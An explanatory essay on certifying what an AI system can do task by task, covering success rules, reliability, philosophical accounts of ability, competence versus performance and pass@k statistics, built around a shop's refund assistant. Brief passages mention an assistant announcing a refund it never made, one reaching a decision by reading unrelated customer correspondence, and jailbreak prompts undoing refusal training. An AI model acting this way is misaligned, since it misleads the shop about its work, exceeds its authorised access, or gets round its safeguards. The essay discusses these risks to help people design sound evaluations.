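# Certifying what an AI system can and cannot do, task by task

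## What goes into a certificate of capability?

A certificate of capability is a statement that a particular AI system can perform a particular task, to a stated standard and under stated conditions. A driving licence is similar. It covers one class of vehicle, and an examiner grants it after watching a sample of driving. For large language models (programs that learn from enormous collections of text and can then write, answer questions and operate other software), people mostly rely on test scores. Methods for drawing firmer conclusions about capability from those scores are recent. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still drafting its guidance on the subject. Its call for comments on the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to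 emerge.

Take an online shop that builds an assistant on a language model to handle refund requests. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the refund policy and pays or refuses. The shop wants to know whether it can let the assistant work alone.

### Why testing has to stand in for a specification

A certifier of ordinary software can start from a specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines the formal kind as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". Engineers write the specification, build a program to meet it and check the program against it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which then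 raises the problem of specifying how to recognise a pedestrian. Nobody has such a specification, which is why engineers train these components on examples. The examples can't replace a specification, because a training set covers only its own members, while a specification covers an unlimited number of possible inputs, including those nobody has seen yet.

The shop is a little better off than the car maker, because it has a refund policy and can write much of it as rules, such as a thirty-day limit, proof of identity and a maximum amount. Other parts will be harder to write as rules. Two employees may well disagree, for example, on whether "the colour looks cheaper than in the photo" describes a faulty product. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same problem in machinery with learned components, where the requirements are scattered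 across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unspoken expectations.

Even a perfect policy, though, would only describe what the assistant should do, and no document lists what it will do. Its developers never wrote refund-handling instructions that an inspector could read. Models of this kind learn from data, and their inner workings remain poorly understood, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. So the inspector has to give the assistant refund requests and see how it handles them.

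Watching a sample works well with people because they are alike in so many ways. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers test job candidates on the skills that set them apart and assume the rest. Someone who can settle a dispute over a broken kettle can surely read a date. Employers can't make the same assumption about an AI system. Its skills are usually called "jagged" because it may do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at something basic. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a user can get a crisp, correct answer to one prompt and a plausible, confident error on another that seems nearly identical. A change of phrasing or formatting can be enough to cause the error. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to how people predict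 performance. They rely on the mental processes behind their own performance, some of which AI systems lack, so they guess badly at how success on one task carries over to the next.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) therefore write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a single correct output "proves nothing". That is slightly too strong. One success shows that the system can sometimes succeed, but it leaves the shop with almost no idea how often. Prunty and colleagues hope to predict success on new tasks from a "capability profile", a set of underlying ability levels. Where such predictions are unproven, the cautious choice is to certify a system one task at a time.

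### Task, item, trial, benchmark

Evaluators have not settled on common terms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) organizes the terms already in use into a scheme. It defines a *task* as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from possible inputs to outputs or actions. For certification, it helps to make explicit the population of problem instances and the rule for what counts as success within that definition. The shop's task is then all the refund requests its customers may send, together with the rule for handling them correctly.

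An *item* is one instance of the task. For example, a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked nineteen days ago and that she wants her $64 back, and the shop's database holds the matching order. A *trial* is one attempt by the assistant at that item, from the customer's first message to the end of the conversation. Evaluators run many trials on the same item because a language model's output varies from run to run. NAAIMES, a network of ten governments and blocs that work together on AI measurement, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the variation persists even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that should remove randomness from the model's choice of words. One cause is the way a provider's computers process requests in batches.

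A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The shop might keep two hundred old refund requests and run every candidate model on them.

In evaluation reports, "task" can mean either a kind of job or a single test item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses it in the second sense, for a test with its own inputs and success criteria. "Passes 90% of tasks" could therefore mean that a system handles nine in ten refund requests or nine in ten different jobs.

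### The success rule

The same guide sketches a rule for a case close to this one, a refund for a frustrated customer. Software checks that the shop's records show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. It also checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns of conversation. A second language model reads the exchange and judges whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

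The shop still has to decide how to combine these checks. Anthropic describes a strict version, in which every check must pass, and a weighted one, in which the total must reach a certain score. Under the weighted version, a charming reply can make up for a skipped identity check. The software looks at the shop's records as well as the conversation, because an assistant can announce a refund that it never made. The sketch covers only customers who are owed money, but Anthropic advises testing both cases where an action should occur and cases where it should not. The shop therefore also needs items that should end in a polite refusal, because otherwise an assistant that paid everybody could get full marks.

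Writing the rule fills in part of the missing specification. Two engineers can read the same product description and disagree about edge cases, and a set of tests forces them to decide, though they may decide badly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considered this a better solution for the user than the test allowed for, but an airline might still want it marked as a failure.

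Carro and colleagues also separate the criterion from the metric, the number evaluators use to quantify it. For the shop, the criterion is correct handling, and the metric might be the share of trials that pass every check. A shop that confuses the two could count closed tickets without checking whether those customers were served correctly.

### Performance, capability, reliability

*Performance* is what the assistant did in a particular test, such as handling 188 of 200 requests correctly. *Capability* is what it would reliably achieve if given the task under stated conditions. Carro and colleagues observe that a failed test does not necessarily show that the capability is absent. The evaluator may have written a poor prompt or forgotten to connect the order database. What it means to say that a machine "would succeed if it tried" is a separate philosophical question.

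*Reliability* is how often, and how consistently, the assistant succeeds across trials and ordinary variations of the task. Engineers have an older, stricter definition, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes from an international standard: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The comment argues that average accuracy cannot substitute for reliability in this sense. For example, suppose two assistants at the refund desk each get 90% of requests right. One always fails when the customer paid by gift card and never otherwise. The other's failures follow no pattern anyone can find. The shop can send gift-card orders to an employee and leave everything else to the first assistant, which in effect qualifies for a very good certificate on a narrower task. With the second, the shop must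 either review every conversation or accept the errors.

### The seven parts

A certificate for the refund assistant might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Release 4.2 of the refund assistant correctly handles at least 97% of refund requests written in English about website orders of up to $100. It does so with access to the order database and the payment system, and no employee reviewing its decisions. "Correctly handles" means it passes every check in the attached list. The confidence level is 95%. This certificate lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the refund policy.

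This short text contains a system version, a task population, operating conditions, a success rule, a threshold, a confidence level and an expiry.

The version has to identify both the language model and the setup in which it was tested. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools. It works inside a program that passes it information and carries out its commands, and Anthropic treats the model and the program together as the thing under test. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the model version, the company that serves it, the version of the test code and every relevant setting. The same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company serves it.

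A certificate applies only to the task population it specifies. If that population excludes requests written in Polish, the certificate gives no evidence about whether the system can handle them. The certificate should also specify the operating conditions. Carro and colleagues' scheme records the means of access, settings, tools and computing budget used in the test as the "operational context". In a certificate, these conditions also limit use, because the evidence applies only where the conditions of work resemble those of the test. The certificate should include limits on the system's authority as well. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should be task-specific and should check whether an agent finished the job, stayed within its authorised limits and left a record that others can review. An assistant that reaches the right refund by reading a customer's unrelated correspondence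 should fail.

People easily confuse the two percentages. The 97% is the reliability threshold, which the shop chooses by deciding how many mishandled requests it will tolerate. No test can make that decision. The 95% is the confidence level of the statistical procedure. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh samples of requests, the lower bound they calculated would be no higher than the true success rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. A shop could demand a high threshold with modest confidence, or the reverse.

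The 2025 framework has a counterpart for each of these six parts but none for an expiry, because it describes evaluations, which happen once. The expiry comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes certificates of how independently an agent may act. Each certificate would apply to one set of technical specifications and one operating environment, and a change to either could invalidate it, so an expiry date alone is not enough. If the shop cuts its refund period from thirty days to fourteen, the certificate lapses even though the assistant is unchanged.

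### What "85% on MMLU" leaves out

Prunty and colleagues use "85% on MMLU" as their example of an ordinary capability claim. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a well-known benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The claim covers very little of the seven parts.

The 85% claim doesn't identify the system. A model name would help, but it wouldn't specify the settings or the provider. The claim also gives a measured score without a threshold, since nobody has stated what score would be enough or for what purpose. It has no confidence level or expiry date.

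Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but El Filali and Bedar describe two ways of marking them. The evaluator can let the model write out an answer, or can compare the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D without having it write anything. The second method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it may overestimate a model that happens to suit the format. The bare figure does not specify the marking method or the wording of the prompt, so both the success rule and the operating conditions are missing.

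The remaining part of the claim, the task population, seems the strongest but is ambiguous. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it must account for which questions the benchmark's makers happened to pick. "85% on MMLU" could be a claim about either kind of accuracy, but neither covers refund requests.

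The score is still useful. A developer who changes a training recipe and sees the MMLU result fall by twenty points learns that something broke, as El Filali and Bedar note, and the absolute figure hardly matters for that purpose. Problems arise when someone treats the same figure as permission to act.

### Who relies on the certificate

Carro and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters use them to decide whether it can automate particular tasks. Safety evaluators, who may work for a developer, a government or an independent body, have a further need. The certificate has the same seven parts for all of these groups, but which parts matter most differs from group to group.

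A buyer such as the shop must decide which tasks to automate, which to leave with employees and which to share between the two. Prunty and colleagues argue that such a buyer should care about predictability above all, and that a weaker system with systematic failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one whose failures follow no pattern. So the shop needs a task population that matches its own customers, and it needs to know where the errors fall. It also needs to know how much supervision the system is certified to work under. In the Princeton comment's example, an agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate for assisting a person who checks the results but inadequate for working alone.

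A regulator decides whether to permit a use that will affect people who never chose the system. The law often gives few details to guide that decision. El Filali and Bedar point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but doesn't specify what such an evaluation should contain. The regulator therefore has to ask whether the proposed use falls within the certified conditions and whether anyone besides the developer has checked the evidence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that the developer submit a working agent along with its case for certification, and that the certifying body run its own tests. The regulator also has to consider how severe the failures are, because a 97% success rate counts a clumsy apology and a payment to a fraudster equally.

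A safety evaluator may have to show that a system cannot do something, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The threshold then becomes a ceiling that the system must stay under. A poor test result is also harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have failed to bring it out. Using prompts, tools, computing time and further training to draw out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task, because results depend so heavily on the prompt and the chosen examples. The shop sets its assistant's prompt, so it can ignore the possibility that a better one would make the assistant better at refunds, but a safety evaluator has to account for prompts that other people will write.

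## What does it mean to say that a model can do a task?

Suppose the refund assistant correctly pays a customer $64 for a cracked kettle. That is a fact about one conversation, but saying that the assistant *can* handle refunds makes a claim about conversations that haven't happened. Philosophers have argued for over a century about what makes such claims true, mostly with people in mind. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts their work to machine learning. It proposes, roughly, that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The quotation marks are in the original, and the account doesn't require a model to have a will or intentions.

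### The simple conditional analysis

Without the word "reliably", this is an old idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) calls the conditional analysis: a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. It gets most everyday cases right. Someone sitting in a chair can walk, since she would walk if she tried, and she can't fly, since she would fail if she tried.

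Keith Lehrer challenged the conditional analysis in 1968 with the example of a man who is offered a bowl of sweets. Some of them are small red sugar balls, which he has a pathological aversion to, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to take one even though the conditional is true of him. The conditional can also be false of someone who has the ability. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have holed it if she tried, yet she presumably has the ability to hole easy putts.

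Defenders of the conditional analysis can answer the golfer example by separating general from specific abilities. A pianist on a train with no piano has the general ability to play a sonata she has practised for years, but lacks the specific ability to play it there and then. The golfer likewise kept the general ability but lacked the specific one on that putt, and the conditional analysis only has to account for specific abilities. When somebody disconnects the order database, the refund assistant also keeps its general ability but lacks the specific one.

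This does not solve the problem of the sweets. Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a person is able to do something if there is a "practically available" action such that, if she tried that action, she would do the thing in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they never explain why taking a red sweet is practically available to most people and not to Lehrer's man. Other philosophers treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which remains even when packaging inside the glass would stop it breaking. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that this approach runs into some of the same problems as the conditional analysis. Jaster later proposed that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The golfer easily meets this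 condition. Of all these accounts, Jaster's is the closest to a success rate.

### Harding and Sharadin's version, clause by clause

Harding and Sharadin hold that a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across instances of the task when the best explanation of that output is that it was aimed at doing the task.

As with a certificate, an evaluator first has to define the success rule. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. An evaluator could hand him vases and check his verdicts, or ask him to list the features that distinguish a forgery. Both seem to test the same ability, but Kevin might pass one and fail the other.

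The background conditions are whatever surrounds the system during the test. For Kevin, they include the lighting and whether he may pick up the vase. For a language model, the authors define the system as only the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores each possible next token. The wording of the prompt, the method of picking a token from the scores, and any content filters or tools are background conditions. Because the definition requires only *some* set of conditions, one good prompt is enough to establish an ability, however many others fail. A fair comparison of two models may therefore need different prompts, so that each model is tested under the conditions that suit it best.

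This is too generous for a product already in use. The paper therefore allows for a "deployment-specific" ability. To test it, the evaluator holds fixed everything the user can't change and draws test items like those the model will receive in use. A certificate for the refund assistant covers this narrower kind of ability.

The authors defend the word "reliably" with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM might give any correct answer that a real model gives, but hardly anyone would conclude that it can do arithmetic or law. The authors set no figure for how often a model must succeed, because the right threshold depends on the capability. For hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. Later papers build a threshold into the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies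 one to each problem separately, to exclude lucky guesses, while *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages over many questions and prompt wordings and requires the average to stay significantly above a baseline. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it could have the capability under the averaging definition but lack it for the unsolved half under the per-problem definition. There is also a dispute over whether abilities come in degrees.

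The remaining term to define is "trying". Imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. The paper's test is to change the input and see whether the output changes. Changing 23 to 24 alters the sum, so a model that was adding should change its answer, but this one won't. Suppose instead that the user had told the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happened to print 57. The evaluator can replace the plus sign with the word "plus", which doesn't alter the sum. A model that was adding would still print 57, but this one probably wouldn't. An output counts as an attempt at the task if it changes with input changes that matter to the task and stays the same under those that don't. The output need not be correct, so a model can try and fail.

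The evaluator generates many items, runs the model on them under several sets of conditions, and discards the outputs that fail a pre-chosen test of whether the model was trying. The model has the ability if the remaining outputs show that it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions.

Harding and Sharadin use this to explain what common techniques do. Putting worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task. Asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it makes the attempt. Developers also train models on human preferences between answers, partly so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities this training changes how often a model tries but has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try, which would explain why a "jailbreak" prompt can bring the harmful behaviour back. Experiments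 on elicitation test how far evaluators can draw out hidden abilities.

### Competence and performance

The idea that a system may be able to do more than it shows comes from linguistics. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it in actual situations. Ordinary speech is full of false starts and abandoned sentences, but nobody infers from them that the speakers don't know their grammar. For Chomsky, dispositions to respond may be evidence of competence, but they are not what linguistics studies. Harding and Sharadin borrow the distinction, but they define an ability by how a model *would* respond, which is much closer to the dispositions Chomsky set aside. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, also avoid the word "knowledge", because it may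 properly apply only to people. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machine vision. Psychologists had learned from infants that failures can be misleading. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface, so they know more about gravity than their clumsy handling shows. Firestone wanted machines' failures to be interpreted with the same care. Image classifiers had labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which looked absurd. But when Zhou and Firestone gave people the patterns with the machine's restriction, a short list of labels and no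 way to answer "none of these", people tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict.

Fair conditions can also confirm a failure. Researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim, sign language so that his vocal tract would not limit him, and he still didn't acquire its grammar. Firestone's comparable example for machines is a set of nine image networks that were trained to judge whether two shapes are the same or different and scored at or near chance. The task had only two possible answers and people find it trivial, so a restriction like the one in the crossword case can't explain the failure.

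Many language model failures come from the test itself. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, as Millière and Rathkopf recount. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and software that misreads the model's reply as possible causes of a single wrong answer.

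Sometimes a model fails a task because of an error in an earlier step. For example, the refund assistant might reject a valid claim because it misread the date in a photograph of the receipt. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, offers a way to test for this. The evaluator measures success with no help, with the correct result of the earlier step supplied, and with a false result supplied. If the assistant applies the policy properly once it has the right date, the shop only needs to improve how the assistant reads receipts.

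A success can mislead in the same way. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs. One of its cues was whether the picture contained a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. It could do well on those photographs but go wrong in a clinic that includes a ruler in every picture. Similarly, Kevin could seem to be detecting forged vases when he was only picking out battered ones, if the forgeries happened to be battered.

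*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the distinction as a guard against both wrongly granting a model a capacity and wrongly denying it one, but the second error gets less attention. Millière and Rathkopf complain that when researchers apply the distinction to language models, they almost always do so to explain away the models' successes.

### One puzzle, two prompts

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third peg. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 15 need 32,767. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that past a certain level of difficulty,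 such models stop producing valid solutions and their answers tend to become shorter and less complete.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used a different prompt, which asked for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The tests were preliminary and the models are now old, so the example is more useful for its logic than as a measure of current systems.

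Under the simple conditional analysis, whether these models can solve the puzzle with 15 disks depends on the prompt, since a model fails if it tries to list the moves and succeeds if it tries to write the program. If reliable success under some conditions is enough, they can solve it. Harding and Sharadin's account also requires ruling out coincidence, which matters here because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model might be reciting. An evaluator could test for this by forbidding direct moves between the first and last pegs and checking whether the model adapts the program.

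Even if it does, the new prompt has changed what counts as success. The model writes a short program, and a computer writes out the 32,767 moves when somebody runs it. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the evaluators have tested two versions of the ability, and a model can have one without the other. Under the averaging definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the verdict would depend on how many prompts of each kind went into the average.

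The *Comment* itself draws a conclusion about competence, that the reasoning was intact but concealed by the demand to list every move. That may be right for some failures. The retest in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* splits the puzzle into stages for Gemini 2.5 Pro so that each answer is short. If a model still fails such a test, the length limit is not the only cause. *BeyondBench* (2025) records a mistake that came too early for length to be a good explanation. Qwen3-4B, a small model given 7 disks, played correctly through move 22 and then moved disk 5 onto a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63, which is the right number for 6 disks. The model had lost track of where the disks were. A robot moving real disks needs to keep track of them but a programmer's assistant does not, so whether this failure is "only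 performance" depends on the task.

### Can anyone observe a model trying?

Harding and Sharadin concede that their test is coarse. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input changes the correct output, so there is almost nothing irrelevant to vary. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question to be sure that it no longer matches text the model has memorised.

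A more awkward problem is that the test can misclassify incompetence as a lack of trying. Suppose a model that is bad at addition answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" and 56 to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Its answer changed when only the phrasing did, so by the rule it wasn't trying to add, and the procedure discards the output. If enough outputs are discarded this way, a model that adds badly will look like one that adds well but seldom tries. The paper does warn against claiming an ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of items, and it presents the test as one option among several. The warning matters in practice. If an assistant attempts 400 of 1,000 refund requests and gets 390 right, it succeeds in 97.5% of its attempts but serves only 39% of the customers, and the shop should certify the second figure. A safety evaluator has the opposite worry, because a model that refuses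 600 dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them.

Lehrer's example of the sweets applies to models too. Suppose that, after safety training, no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing the idea of a practically available action, and they measure availability by the probability that the model will produce an output that counts as that action. This measure is more definite than anything the philosophers offer for the man with the sweets. It also makes availability a matter of degree, so somebody must decide how improbable an output has to be before the model counts as unable to produce it.

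### Is it the same system with another prompt?

If the prompt counts as mere background, a model could get credit for copying out an answer contained in a long enough prompt. The requirement that the model try to do the task is supposed to rule this out, since copying is different from solving. Tools are harder to classify. A model connected to a Lua interpreter can produce all 32,767 moves, but it is debatable whether to credit the model alone or the model and interpreter together.

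Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they treat whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and they count a sufficiently elaborate arrangement of prompts and repeated calls as a new model. Further training also produces a new model, but if a very small amount of it brings out an ability, they take that as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* instead calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. If a skill appears after an hour of training with little compute, Harding and Sharadin could therefore take this as evidence that the model already had the ability, while under the *Master Key* definition it could be evidence that the ability was absent.

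The shop can avoid the argument by certifying the model together with its prompt and tools, but a safety evaluator can't do this if other people will be free to use the model with their own prompts and tools.

### Is behaviour enough?

Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all. People find sentences harder with each added level of nesting, and the usual explanation is limited working memory. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, and so no reason to credit them with a competence that their performance doesn't show. Experiments on other tasks weaken this objection but do not refute it. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat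 its internal processing before it answers. On one sentence-completion item, it favoured the wrong word after a few repetitions and the right one after more. This is much like a person who needs a moment to think, although the item did not involve nested grammar.

Others want to examine the model's internals. *XCOMPS* (2025) treats a model's replies to prompts as evidence of performance and its internal activation patterns as a direct measure of competence. "Direct" is too strong, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Harding and Sharadin more carefully accept that finding the best explanation of an output may require intervening on the model's internal representations to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

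Some scientists recommend a stricter rule, under which behaviour is evidence of a cognitive capability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Rushing (2024) examines this rule in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. Applied to deception, the rule would require a safety evaluator to disregard a model's deceptive behaviour until she had a theory that justified counting it as evidence.

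How much a system's internal workings matter to a certifier depends on whether the system will face new cases. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin working for an auctioneer who shows him only vases he has memorised. He does the job well, but he can't detect forgeries in general. Similarly, Millière and Rathkopf deny that a machine that looks up memorised sums is competent at addition, because it fails on any sum outside its table. The refund desk gets new requests every day, so it matters whether an assistant with a perfect score on old requests has learned the policy or has only seen those requests before.

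## Does a model either know a task or not, or does it come in degrees?

Suppose the shop wants to hand over ten office tasks, from changing a delivery address to paying a refund, and tests two systems on them. For simplicity, each task has only one test item, which the evaluators can repeat as often as they like. System A succeeds every time on eight tasks and never on the other two, while System B succeeds 80% of the time on each of the ten, so both score 80% overall.

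"It knows eight of the ten tasks" is true of system A but not of system B. The shop can use A for those eight and keep the other two for its staff. An evaluator who ran every task once might well see B succeed on eight and describe it the same way, but B would probably succeed on a different eight in the next run. The average doesn't show this difference, just as it didn't for the two refund assistants that were both right 90% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to judging agents by accuracy alone for the same reason in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

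Repeated trials do separate the two systems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent trials at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If p is the system's success rate on the item, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

Retrying doesn't help system A, but system B will almost certainly succeed given enough attempts. That helps a programmer a lot if they can run each attempt against a set of tests and keep the one that works. The refund desk can't do this, because a wrong payment has left the account before anyone tries again. Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency directly, as the average of (2p − 1)² over all items, which is 1 for system A and 0.36 for system B. A system that always failed would also score 1,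 so a high consistency score doesn't by itself show that a system can do the task.

### Work out each item's rate before averaging

Someone who knew only A's average might raise 80% to the eighth power and get a 17% chance of success, the same as for B. That would be correct if the eight tasks were picked at random, one after another. A and B do equally badly on such a queue, but the shop can prevent A's failures by taking two tasks out of it.

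Pass^8 concerns eight trials at the same item, so the evaluator has to calculate it for each item and then take the average. For system A, eight tasks contribute 1 and two contribute 0, which gives 80%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a less extreme example. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its average success rate is 35%. The correct pass^2 is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 19%, but squaring the average gives only 12%. Pooling the items makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high unless every item has the same success rate.

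An evaluator has to estimate p from a limited number of trials. If an item has 8 successes in 10 trials, the plug-in estimate of pass^8 uses 8/10 for p and gives (8/10)^8, or 17%. The combinatorial estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of eight trials, chosen from the ten, that contain only successes. Only one of the 45 possible sets does, so this estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. With c successes in n trials, the combinatorial estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

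Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, use this same case and interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. That reads too much into one estimate, because the chance is 17% if the true rate is 80%. The combinatorial estimate is right only on average, over many batches of trials. At a true rate of 80%, ten trials produce ten successes about 11% of the time, nine 27% and eight 30%. The corresponding estimates are 100%, 20% and 2.2%, and the estimate is zero for fewer successes. Weighted by how often they occur, these estimates average 17%, which matches the true chance. The plug-in estimates average 29%, which is far too high, because a lucky batch raises p^8 by more than an unlucky batch lowers it. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, prove that the plug-in estimate of pass^k has this upward bias in general.

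So the combinatorial estimate is unbiased but very noisy for a single item, and is best averaged over many. It also requires at least k trials per item. When there are fewer, Tironi and colleagues estimate how success rates are spread across all the items and calculate pass^k from that spread. In a test on 3,600 graduate-level science questions with five trials each, this reduced the average error for runs of up to 60 trials to 1.42 percentage points, from 13.65 with the plug-in method. They still recommend the combinatorial estimate when there are enough trials.

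### Are real systems more like A or B?

A single trial on a randomly chosen item succeeds with probability 0.8 for both systems, so its outcome has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Milletarì and Kundu divide this kind of variance into a part that comes from differences between items and a part that comes from chance within each item. The intraclass correlation is the first part's share of the total. It is 1 for system A, where all the variance comes from differences between items, and 0 for system B, where all of it comes from chance.

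Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, measured it in 147,002 runs in which coding agents built on Qwen and MiniMax models tried to resolve issues in real software projects. It was between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four combinations of model and agent software, so these agents were much closer to system A. An agent's success rate on an issue, calculated from half of its attempts, was enough to rank a successful run above a failed one 97% of the time. But where an agent had both succeeded and failed at the same issue, its failures were like system B's, and nothing in the first 20,000 tokens of a run predicted which attempt would succeed.

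More recent models show the same pattern. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave agents four attempts to repair each of 250 software projects with planted security flaws, without hinting where the flaws were. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 projects, none on 68 and some on 44. If it had had a 64% chance of success on every project, matching its average, it would have passed all four attempts on about 42, none on about 4 and some on about 200. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher average but was less consistent, repairing 132 projects every time, 66 sometimes and 52 never. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a far cheaper model, had mixed results on 92.

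Clustering is weaker on some other benchmarks. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests agents on programming game logic. Given three attempts at each item, the three models each passed some attempts and failed others on between 26% and 36% of items. Those figures imply an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, about halfway between the two systems.

Testing each item only a few times can also make results look more clustered at "always" and "never" than they are. An item with a true success rate of 90% will pass all four of its attempts about two thirds of the time, and calling it "always" solved would then be slightly wrong. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the same warning about "never": an item that a system solves one time in ten goes unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. In that work, a small coding model failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 items. Modified versions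 of the agent then had eight more runs at each of those 83 items and solved only 7 of them. If the true rate had been 10% on every item, they should have solved about 47, so the true rate on most of those items really was close to zero.

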